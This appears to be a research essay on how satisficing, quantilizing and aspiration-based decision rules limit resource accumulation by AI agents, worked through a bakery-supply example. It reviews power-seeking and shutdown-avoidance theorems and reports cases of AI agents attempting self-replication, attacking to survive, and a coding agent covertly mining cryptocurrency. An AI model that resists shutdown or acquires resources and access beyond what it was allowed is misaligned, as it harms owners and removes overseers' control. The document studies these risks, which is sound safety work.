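Search costs and moving standards apply fairly directly to artificial agents. An agent can lower its standard when suppliers' offers are poor, or base it on the cost of getting another quote. Moving standards may even be useful in agents that learn. *The pursuit of happiness* used simulated reinforcement-learning agents to study the effects of comparing an outcome with others and of *habituation*, in which an outcome becomes less rewarding as the agent gets used to it. Both helped agents adapt, but the paper warns that in people the same tendencies can lead to never-ending wants. A standard that rises after every success is useful when an agent is looking for better suppliers, but it is dangerous if the agent also uses it to decide how much to buy.

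Income targets carry over much less well, because the human version depends on work being a burden. In Farber's model, a dollar above the target still has a positive value, 1 − α, so a driver who found work no burden would never have a reason to go home. A tireless agent with the same preferences about money would never slow down or stop at a target. To reproduce the driver's behaviour, a designer would also have to penalize the agent for time spent working, or make dollars above the target worth nothing.

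In Hsee's experiments on mindless accumulation, participants eventually stopped because they got tired, and the cap made them happier partly because they had music to go back to. An agent that places orders doesn't get tired and has no leisure to return to, so only its goal, its search rule or an outside limit will stop it. The simple remedy from the joke experiment is still worth trying, since the owner can require the agent to write down how much it needs before it starts buying. The agent might not stop at that figure, though. In the gambling experiments, choosing a target first made several models more likely to go bankrupt.

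## Why an agent with a limited goal may keep accumulating

An agent with a fixed target can still have reasons to acquire more than the target. Suppose the shop agent's only task this week is to secure one delivery of flour by Friday. One delivery is worth 1 to it, no delivery is worth 0, and a second delivery adds nothing. This is a threshold payoff with a target of one.

### One delivery of flour

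Each supplier fails to deliver with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Ordering from one supplier gives a 0.9 chance of success, ordering from two gives 0.99, and ordering from three gives 0.999. After n suppliers, the next one adds 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ to the chance of success.

The agent has a satiation point for flour, but it still values any increase in its chance of getting flour, until that chance reaches certainty. If placing orders doesn't reduce its utility, it never stops adding suppliers, because each one slightly improves that chance. If each order reduces utility by 0.001, the agent stops at three suppliers, because the third adds 0.009 and the fourth would add only 0.0009.

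Even a very small cost limits the agent a lot. If orders cost a thousandth as much, the agent stops at six suppliers instead of three.

This assumes that the suppliers fail independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a road closure stops every delivery. No number of suppliers can then raise the chance of success above 0.98. But a sack of flour already in the shop would cover almost all the remaining risk, so it would raise the chance of success by about 0.021, far more than a fourth supplier would. An agent facing several kinds of risk therefore has a reason to collect several kinds of resources.

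Checking works the same way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the delivery record is wrong, and each check has a 90% chance of catching an error in time to reorder. The first check is worth about 0.009 and the second about 0.0009. The agent therefore checks once if each check costs 0.001, but keeps checking if checks are free. The agent may also have reason to protect the flour it has. A lock that prevents a 0.001 chance of theft each week is barely worth buying for one week, but is worth about 0.05 over a year. The goal "always have flour" therefore gives the agent much more reason to buy locks, vans and spare storage than "have flour on Friday" does.

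The agent could also fail if it is switched off before Friday, but once it has placed three orders, the flour will probably come whether or not it is running. Staying on would help only if all three suppliers failed, which has a probability of 0.001.

A set-point payoff reduces the surplus but doesn't remove the incentive to accumulate. If each unneeded load of flour lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, the agent stops at two suppliers, because a third would probably only add to the surplus. It could still accumulate other resources, such as cash for an emergency order.

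A limited goal does cap how much the agent will sacrifice to improve its chances. At a 0.999 chance of success, no further action is worth more than 0.001 to it. An agent that wants unlimited profit has no such cap. But the cap only applies to losses that the agent's payoff includes. If the agent reserves flour from every supplier in town and the other bakeries run out, their shortage doesn't lower its payoff unless the designer has made it count.

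### From suppliers to resources in general

Money, equipment, information and time make success more likely at almost any task, so an agent has some reason to acquire more of them whatever its goal. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as its most prominent advocates. Bostrom argues that certain aims make success more likely for agents with very different goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The aims he lists are acquiring resources, surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better and having better technology.

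As Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, something can be useful for many goals without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because the time it would take is worth more than the money. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on the time and resources it takes, the chance of failure and the alternatives. A limited goal can also discourage accumulation. In Gallow's example, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a hoard of resources, since gathering one would delay the milk.

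The flour agent behaves differently because it has until Friday and can arrange backups before then without delaying anything that matters to its goal. A deadline of "as soon as possible" therefore gives an agent less reason to accumulate than "by Friday", though it may also give the agent a reason to cut corners.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the agent always follows the best possible plan. Because the agent's goal is unknown, they take any assignment of rewards and consider every way of shuffling it among the states. One action "tends" to be better than another if it is better under at least as many of these shuffles as the other is.

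*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified game of Pac-Man that ends when Pac-Man dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings, and in four of them the best ending requires Pac-Man to survive.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the best future reward an agent could get from there, averaged over possible goals and excluding the reward for the state itself. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two dead ends has a power of 2/3. Three choices give 3/4 and ten give 10/11, so extra options have sharply diminishing returns in this model.

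The main result is that most goals favour one choice over another if it leaves open a copy of everything the other does, plus something more. An agent that has been switched off is stuck in a single state. So if an agent maximises its average reward over the long run, most goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

These results require a finite world that the agent can fully observe, an agent that plans perfectly, and a particular kind of symmetry between the available futures. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

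### Satisficers are included

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent plan perfectly. They require instead that it be *retargetable*, which roughly means that whenever its settings make it choose from the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging those settings would make it choose from the larger set. Many decision rules meet this condition, including picking at random, minimising utility, satisficing and quantilizing (choosing at random from the best few options).

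The satisficer picks at random among all outcomes worth at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 3 in the Pac-Man example, two of the three endings are always acceptable. If death is worth 0, the satisficer always survives. If death is worth 5 or 10, it survives half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two of the six arrangements and equally likely in the other four.

Averaged over the six arrangements, the satisficer survives two-thirds of the time, as do the maximiser and an agent that chooses its ending by rolling a die. The rate is the same for all three because two of the three endings involve survival, and someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal has no reason to expect one ending more than another. The result therefore doesn't mean that satisficers have a hidden preference for more.

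A modest standard doesn't by itself steer an agent away from acquiring things. The satisficer in the theorem has no preference among acceptable options, so it may well choose one that involves a lot of resources. The result need not hold for an agent that always picks the acceptable option that uses the least money, because that agent doesn't decide on utility alone.

The tendency also depends on how competent the agent is. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning method called DQN never leaves the first room, so no choice of reward can lead it to the treasure elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to retarget by changing the reward, and so will show the tendency more strongly. If so, testing a weak agent could make a limited goal look safer than it is.

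### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives a different reason to distrust satisficing. Its example satisficer values every paperclip equally but aims only for an expected total of at least nine, which it reaches if, for example, it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximiser with the same values would do at least as well on average. So a satisficer that can rewrite its own code can meet its target by becoming a maximiser, if that is easier than working out how to make the paperclips.

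A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its standard only by becoming a maximiser. The satisficer enters a game show with a standard of nine paperclips on average. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers nine, or ten if it turns down the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so it expects 8.5 on average. A maximiser would wait for the ten, so it expects nine. The satisficer therefore turns into a maximiser before the toss. Another reader noted that it could also commit to a whole plan in advance, but it would then be acting like a maximiser anyway.

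One reply is that the limit belongs in the payoff. If paperclips beyond nine are worth nothing, the agent gains nothing by becoming an unlimited paperclip maximiser, and if too many are harmful, it has a reason not to become one. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser with bounded utility, and the two agreed that their remaining dispute was about words. But the choice still matters to a designer, because a maximiser with bounded utility has the flour agent's problem. Armstrong warns that it might obsessively count the paperclips it already has.

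Another reply is to require a minimum probability of success. If the flour agent accepts any plan with at least a 0.99 chance of success, two suppliers are enough, and it can stop there even if more are free. With the threshold payoff, it would stop only if extra suppliers had a cost. But two hundred suppliers would also meet the standard, so the agent should consider cheap plans first or include a penalty for effort. The standard must also be achievable, and with the 2% risk of a road closure, no number of suppliers reaches 0.99. Simon's satisficers lower their standard in such cases, but an agent that can't might keep adding suppliers.

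Armstrong's argument is also weaker for an agent that tries to save effort, because the argument assumes that the agent can rewrite itself more easily than it can do the task. That is unlikely when the task is as simple as calling two flour suppliers. The argument is more worrying for long, complicated tasks given to agents that can change their own code.

For a shop, delegation is a more likely problem. Another reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might build a helper that keeps gathering resources after the satisficer is satisfied. For example, an agent might write a script that reorders flour every week. The script would keep ordering even if the agent had finished its task and had no further use for flour.

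### What the critics dispute

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by assuming that an agent's desires are drawn at random and calculating which choices those desires would favour. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving present desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources, surviving or improving oneself.

The first and third biases can also conflict. An early step that opens up more choices is favoured for making more plans possible, but those plans tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow has "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a given decision. The flour agent's purchases fit the first bias, since it buys backups to leave less to chance, but an agent could also do that by signing one firm contract and acquiring nothing else.

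Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. In Turner and colleagues' model, being switched off is one state among many, so few goals favour it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

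Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by shuffling its rewards. A person who helps an old lady across the street could, mathematically, have had the opposite values and robbed her, but upbringing and learning made the helpful values far more likely. Developers don't choose an agent's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad power-seeking.

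Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent would have to care very little about anything else to accept that result, just as a person who finds money useful won't necessarily rob a bank to get it. This seems right, but a shop owner's worry is more modest. An agent can ruin a small shop by tying up $5,000 in backup stock, even if it respects the law and wishes everyone well. The objections are therefore stronger against the catastrophic conclusion than against ordinary over-buying, which requires only a small benefit to the agent and a cost that its payoff leaves out.

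### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the original claim. His agents maximise expected utility, and their goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He then distinguishes three senses in which agents might converge on a kind of power:

- *Weak* convergence means that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.
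- *Strict* convergence means that it is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
- *Absolute* convergence means that it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

If one position offers everything another does and something extra, convergence is strict, because some agents will want the extra and the rest will be indifferent. If one position lets the agent do better than the other whatever it wants, convergence is absolute. Tarsney suggests that money might have this effect, but notes that this is highly idealised. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither result applies to them directly.

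No ranking of positions by power can predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to avoid it in the first position and avoids it with probability 5/6 in the second. An agent that only wants one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on whether the agent's goal is better served by ruling out an outcome or by making one more likely.

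An agent that needs one delivery of flour is satisfied by almost any future in which the flour arrives. According to Tarsney, such agents particularly want power to protect themselves against the few worst outcomes. A limited goal may therefore lead an agent to gather things that bring safety, such as backups, locks and reserves, rather than things that bring growth.

A limited goal also makes gambling for power much less attractive. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a lot to seek it. The flour agent already has a 0.999 chance of success, so it would accept at most a 0.001 risk of failure in return for complete control. An agent that values every dollar equally would accept almost a 50% risk of losing everything for a chance to double its money.

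An agent can have more power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else having less. If everyone in a group of friends would accept whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggested, each friend has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, or when they draw on the same limited supply.

### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models an agent whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. All the features compete for a limited supply of resources, and more of each included feature is always better for the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the agent ends up pushing the omitted features as low as they can go, because any resources still supporting them could be used to increase an included one.

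Suppose the shop's staff have ten hours a day to divide between serving customers and cleaning. The owner's utility is ln(serving hours) + ln(cleaning hours), but the agent's objective includes only serving. If the staff start with two hours of serving and eight of cleaning, the owner's utility rises from 2.77 to 3.22 as the agent moves them to five hours of each. The agent then keeps moving hours from cleaning to serving. At nine hours of serving and one of cleaning, the owner's utility is 2.20, which is lower than at the start, and it falls without limit as cleaning approaches zero. An owner who judged the agent by its first week could easily conclude that the objective was fine.

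A cap can stop this. If serving hours beyond six add nothing to the agent's payoff, it has no reason to take the remaining four hours from cleaning, and the owner's utility stays at about 3.18. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem no longer applies, because more serving doesn't always increase the agent's payoff.

But the cap works only if six hours of serving are guaranteed. If a worker might call in sick, the agent can make six hours more certain by keeping everyone else on standby at the counter. Cleaning isn't in its objective, so it loses nothing by doing this, like the flour agent with free suppliers. A cap on the listed quantity can therefore still let the agent gradually drain everything that isn't listed, to make sure it reaches the cap.

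Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The designer can keep the agent from changing features that its objective leaves out, or a person can keep updating the objective as the agent works. Neither remedy requires deciding how much is enough. The first would suit the shop if the owner can name the resources the agent must leave alone, even without knowing how much each is worth.

### Acquisition that nobody asked for

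Evidence that real agents accumulate for instrumental reasons is hard to find. Many experiments tell a model to make as much money as possible, so a model that gathers money is following instructions. A surplus that nobody requested may also have another cause. Mona, the agent at a Stockholm café, ordered 3,000 gloves that nobody had asked for, but it more likely lost count than wanted to guard against a shortage.

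He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for instrumental goals more directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They gave language models written tasks in which steps such as copying oneself or avoiding shutdown might help. In one case, a model with the goal of making money began trying to replicate itself, which it had not been asked to do. Models trained heavily with reinforcement learning showed such behaviour more often than models trained mainly on human feedback. The attempted copying is some evidence of unrequested acquisition, but it is limited because a model may respond to a written scenario by telling a story about a dangerous AI.

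Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put LLM agents in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a grid world in which agents gather food to stay alive. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack each other, and nobody told them to survive. When energy was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure, and compliance fell from 100% to 33% when the route crossed a deadly poison zone.

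This is better evidence for self-preservation than for hoarding. An agent that takes energy when it is about to run out needs that energy, and may well stop once it has enough. A grid world with scarce food and an attack option also resembles many games and stories in which characters fight to survive, so the models may have been imitating them. Agents that kept gathering with plenty of energy and a finished task would be stronger evidence of hoarding.

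*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes a case that arose outside an experiment, during the training of a coding agent called ROME. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team traced it to the agent's actions. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. Its task instructions did not call for either action.

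The agent was clearly acquiring something nobody had requested, and it used real computers to do so. It is less clear that the acquisition served another goal. The team described the behaviour as a side effect of using reinforcement learning to train an agent to use tools, but the tasks did not require mining, and the report does not establish that the agent had any use for the coins. It may have been trying out commands it had seen in its training data. Capping the reward for completing coding tasks might have made no difference, but blocking outside connections would have stopped at least part of the behaviour.

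For a cleaner test based on the flour task, researchers could ask an LLM agent for one delivery, without mentioning backups, and vary the suppliers' failure rate and the cost of each order. An agent that accumulates for instrumental reasons should order from more suppliers when they are unreliable, fewer when orders are expensive, and only one when delivery is certain. If it still ordered from five suppliers when delivery was certain, the risk of a failed delivery couldn't explain the surplus, and the researchers would have to look for a miscount, a habit from training or a wish for flour itself.

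## Decision rules that accept good enough

The flour agent kept adding backup suppliers because it compared plans and always took the best one. A designer can change the rule for picking a plan without changing the agent's payoff.

Suppose the shop agent has 1,000 possible plans for the week and ranks them by how much cash each would bring in. Of these, 999 are ordinary plans that would bring in amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. The other plan is to sell the ovens, which would bring in $10,000 but leave the shop unable to bake afterwards. A maximiser would choose this plan because it ranks highest.

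### The plain satisficer

A formal satisficer takes a list of plans, an estimate of each plan's value and a standard. It can return any plan whose estimate meets the standard, and it guarantees nothing else about the plan.

With a standard of $90, about 100 ordinary plans qualify, and so does selling the ovens. An agent that picks at random among them sells the ovens about 1% of the time. An agent that starts with the most lucrative plan and takes the first acceptable one sells the ovens every time. Both agents follow the rule correctly, because it doesn't specify which acceptable plan to take.

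A higher standard makes this worse. If the owner asks for $101, selling the ovens is the only plan that qualifies, so the agent will sell them no matter how it searches. Because that plan meets the standard, the agent has no reason to lower it. A satisficer can therefore be most dangerous when its standard is slightly higher than ordinary plans can achieve.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a rule that avoids this problem by making the standard relative. A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as that of human shopkeepers. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks randomly among them in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, it follows the base distribution.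 As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the base distribution might produce.

If the base is equally likely to choose any of the 1,000 plans, it has a 0.1% chance of selling the ovens. A 10% quantilizer picks from the best 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of selling the ovens. A 1% quantilizer picks from the best ten, which raises the chance to 10%.

When a quantilizer discards the lower-ranked plans, each remaining plan becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for a 10% quantilizer, even if nobody has thought of the harm in advance. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), quantilization is the best of all the strategies that limit expected harm in this way. No plan may exceed 1/q times its base probability, so the most valuable strategy gives the best plans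 as much probability as the limit allows and the rest none.

A small expected harm can still become too large when multiplied by ten. In the example, the 10% quantilizer brings in about $44 a week more from ordinary plans than the base does, but it is also 0.9 percentage points more likely to sell the ovens. If selling them leaves the owner more than about $4,900 worse off overall, the owner would do better with the base.

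### Repeated choices and hidden benefits

The bound applies to a single choice, and it can fail badly when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose human buyers place a double order on one day in ten, at random, and five double orders in a row would bankrupt the shop. The chance of this happening in any given five days is 1 in 100,000. If double orders look the most profitable, a 10% quantilizer that makes a separate choice each morning will place one every day and bankrupt the shop in five days.

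The agent could instead quantilize over whole weeks. The chance of five double orders on those days is then at most ten times the base rate, or 1 in 10,000. But the plans are hard to list, because ten options a day give ten million possible plans for a week and 10³⁰ for a 30-day month. The agent can get the same tenfold bound without listing them by drawing 100 plans from the base and picking at random from the best ten, although very good but rare plans will seldom be among the 100.

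Errors in the estimate can also hide benefits. Suppose half the ordinary plans build up $1,000 of goodwill with suppliers, the other half lose the same amount, and the agent's estimate leaves out both. On average, the base breaks even on goodwill. But if squeezing suppliers brings in more cash, the top 10% may consist almost entirely of plans that lose goodwill, and the quantilizer then loses about $1,000 nearly every week. This is within the bound, because the base's losses average $500 a week before counting its gains, but the quantilizer misses nearly all the gains that offset those losses in the base.

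Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, finds that quantilization gives the best guarantee if there is a limit to how much the estimate can undervalue an action. If the estimate can undervalue actions without limit but overvalue them only by a limited amount, either copying the base distribution or maximising gives a better guarantee. If it can be wrong without limit in both directions, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee.

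Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the base. In each task, the agent's score did not match what the designer wanted. For example, a car that was supposed to reach a finish line scored points for being far to the right, so the maximising agent parked on the right-hand hill. In a pinball game, the maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

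Quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the designer's true measure in all three tasks. A 1% quantilizer also clearly beat simply copying people at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, whereas these agents had to learn from a limited number of recordings, so the pinball result is weak evidence against the theory but a good reason to be cautious about applying it.

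### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still treats more as better. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, gives its agents a target for some measured quantity instead. Overshooting the target counts as a failure, just like falling short.

*Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* explains the method with a household robot that buys apples. The household eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so each week it asks for 26 minus the number it already has. This is the same calculation as an order-up-to level in inventory theory. The robot tries to make the *expected* number of apples it brings home equal to the target, in four steps:

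1. Before starting, it works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected number of apples it could get from each position and with each action.
2. It gives each action its own target. This is the current target if the action can achieve it, and otherwise the nearest number the action can achieve.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
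4. After acting, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now achievable.

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples, and the robot can buy one or two packs of three at the market. If it walks, it will certainly arrive, so it can expect between 3 and 6 apples. If it takes public transport, it has a two-in-three chance of arriving before the market closes, so it can expect between 2 and 4. If it stays at home, it gets 0.

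If the robot takes public transport, its target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, which is 2.5. When it arrives, the range is 3 to 6, so its target becomes 3.75. It meets this target on average by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. Since it arrives two times in three, its average over all trips is 2/3 × 3.75, or 2.5. The robot could also have averaged 2.5 by staying at home with probability 1/6 and otherwise walking to buy one pack.

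If the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable, this procedure always meets the target on average. That suits weekly shopping, where errors cancel out, but an average can hide terrible outcomes. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could meet the target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm is designed to avoid this by choosing intermediate actions. But if it takes an action whose range doesn't include the current target, it behaves from then on like a maximiser or minimiser of the measured quantity.

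*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to ranges and to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might aim to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. At each step, it shifts and shrinks the set of acceptable results to fit what each action can achieve, then mixes actions so that the average result stays within the original set.

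A rule that accepts good enough usually leaves several acceptable options, and the agent can choose among them for safety. It could favour actions close to what people normally do, or avoid positions from which it could make the world very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimising any such safety measure, since that would bring back the problem they are trying to avoid.

A target range also limits the flour agent's free backup orders. If the agent aims for a chance of delivery between 0.9 and 0.99, one or two suppliers are enough, and a third would raise the chance to 0.999, above the range. But if the only supplier is 99.9% reliable, the agent would have to skip the order nearly 1% of the time to stay in range, which no owner would want. Removing the upper limit fixes this but makes two hundred suppliers acceptable again. An upper limit therefore makes more sense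 on what the agent uses, such as money or the number of orders, than on its chance of success.

### Satisficing while learning

So far, the agent has had an estimate of what each plan will bring in, but often it can only find out by trying. Researchers study this with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's result. Its *regret* is how much worse it has done, on average, than if it had used the best option from the start.

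Suppose supplier A delivers on time 90% of the time and supplier B 95%, but the agent doesn't know these figures. To limit its regret, it has to keep testing whichever supplier looks worse, in case that supplier has just had bad luck. Even with the best learning methods, regret keeps growing, but more and more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of orders.

A satisficing agent counts regret only when it uses a supplier below a set standard, say 85%. If at least one supplier is better than the standard, the agent's total expected regret can stay below a fixed limit, however many orders it places, because it only has to avoid bad suppliers, not rank the good ones. If it keeps using a bad supplier, it soon finds out that the supplier is bad.

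The guarantee is limited because the agent only has to find a supplier that meets the standard. An agent that settles on A has no further satisficing regret, but it gets five more late deliveries per hundred orders than it would from B. Settling on A makes sense if suppliers change often or testing is expensive, but it is a poor choice if the agent will place thousands of orders. If the owner sets the standard at 97%, neither supplier meets it, and the agent has to go back to looking for the best one.

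### Thresholds in generated text

Some systems maximize one aim and accept "good enough" on the rest. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that makes a language model's replies as helpful as possible while keeping other qualities, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. It does this while the model generates a reply, without retraining the model.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely next tokens and estimates how a reply continuing from each would score on every criterion. It then makes the tokens that lead to better scores more likely, while penalising large departures from the model's usual behaviour. It gives each secondary criterion only enough weight to reach its threshold. If the reply is already harmless enough, harmlessness gets no weight, just as an extra dollar was worth nothing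 to the capped agent once it had reached both caps.

To choose a threshold, the researchers scored replies for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so they took −12 as good enough. On a safety dataset, SITAlign then raised the rate at which replies won or tied on helpfulness by 22.3% compared with a rival method that maximises a weighted sum of the criteria. In a test that combined helpfulness with humour, the gain was about 10%. As expected, the rival scored higher on the criteria that SITAlign only held to a threshold.

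These results support using thresholds when further gains in a secondary quality are worth little, but they came from small models, with GPT-4 used in place of human judges. The threshold also applies to the average score rather than to each reply. A model that scores −2 on half its replies and −22 on the other half meets a threshold of −12, although half its replies fall far below it. A limit on the average level of food-safety violations would therefore be unsuitable for a shop agent.

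### Why capability matters

Satisficing and quantilizing limit how hard an agent searches, whereas a cap on the payoff limits the agent's objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues mathematically that limiting the search may matter more for very capable agents.

In a model by Marklund and colleagues, a designer's preferences about outcomes are too complicated to write down, so the agent gets a simpler stand-in reward. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses whatever maximises the stand-in. The model compares this agent with one that acts without any information, which is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there. It also compares it with an agent that competently pursues an unrelated goal, which may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Performance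 is called *catastrophic* if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two comparison agents.

They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the stand-in to contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D increases as the results of competently pursuing an unrelated goal get worse relative to the safety threshold. D is divided by p because any single safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply a list of roughly 1/p alternatives.

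If the safety threshold is 0.5 on Marklund and colleagues' scale, pursuing an unrelated goal scores about 0.01, and p is one in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. They think the real requirement is far larger. For an agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

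The proof's main weakness is how it treats similar outcomes. Its first version assumes that an agent can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is. But an agent that learns that the owner wants to keep the ovens can guess that the owner also wants to keep the fridges. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because a group may be as hard to bring about as any one outcome in it. That seems doubtful for broad groups, since a capable agent can almost always make sure that the shop is still open on Friday, even if it can't control every detail.

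The theorem covers any fixed reward for outcomes, including a capped one. In the oven example, capping the payoff at $90 would make selling the ovens tie with about 100 ordinary plans. The cap alone gives the agent no reason to reject the sale, so its choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some stand-in reward and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than acting without information. They limit the agent by penalising it for departing from uninformed behaviour, much as AI developers keep a model close to its original version during later training. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimisation, and it holds only if some of the equally promising uninformed policies turn out better than others.

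This kind of penalty can give much weaker protection than a quantilizer. Suppose the penalty is so strict that the agent is only about 10% more likely to choose the best ordinary plan than the worst. The agent would still sell the ovens about 95% of the time, because selling them appears to bring in a hundred times as much as the best ordinary plan. A 10% quantilizer sells them 1% of the time, because it uses only the plans' ranking and not how far ahead the best one seems to be.

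### Stopping, extreme plans and delegation

An owner can compare these rules by testing whether the agent stops acquiring things, avoids extreme plans, and keeps its limits when it can build or hire another agent.

| Rule | Stops acquiring | Avoids extreme plans | Keeps its limits when delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | No, it only stops searching | No | No |
| Quantilizer | Only if the base does | Partly | If the base rarely delegates |
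| Aspiration-based agent | Yes, for quantities with an upper limit | Partly | Unresolved |
| SITAlign | Only for secondary criteria | Partly, by staying close to the original model | Not tested |

A quantilizer has no threshold of its own for how much is enough. If human buyers order 3,000 gloves once in a thousand purchases, a 10% quantilizer does so at most once in a hundred, but it will keep buying gloves for as long as the human buyers do.

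Delegation is the hardest test for these rules. Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that a satisficer will build another satisficer but may just as readily build a maximiser. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raises the same concern. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer may avoid this, because handing control to a maximiser would be very unusual under the base distribution. But if the base distribution hands 5% of tasks to an optimising program and doing so looks best, a 10% quantilizer will hand over half of them. Since software agents now routinely call other agents, delegation may no longer be unusual enough for this protection to work.

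An agent might also remove its own randomness. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* points out that an agent with an ordinary utility function gains nothing by randomising unless its best options are tied, so a more reflective agent would tend to stop. The post argues that a different kind of agent could be designed to keep randomising however intelligent it became.

An aspiration-based agent has less reason to hire a maximiser, since a helper that buys as many apples as possible would overshoot the target. It might still hire one to hit the target exactly, and that helper could use extreme methods. *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction* suggests in a footnote a rule against causing other agents to maximise, but leaves it outside the project's scope. The project also assumes that developers write the decision rule directly into the program. But training shapes how an LLM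 agent makes decisions, and developers can't simply insert a quantilizer.

A shop owner can apply such a rule from outside the model. For example, the LLM could propose 100 orders, and ordinary software could rank them and pick at random from the best ten. An order that the model would propose once in 10,000 tries would then go through in at most one in 1,000 selections. This would help with rare, extreme proposals but not with Mona's gloves, because a model that has the wrong stock count will probably repeat the mistake in most of its 100 proposals.

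## Satiation as a reward in training

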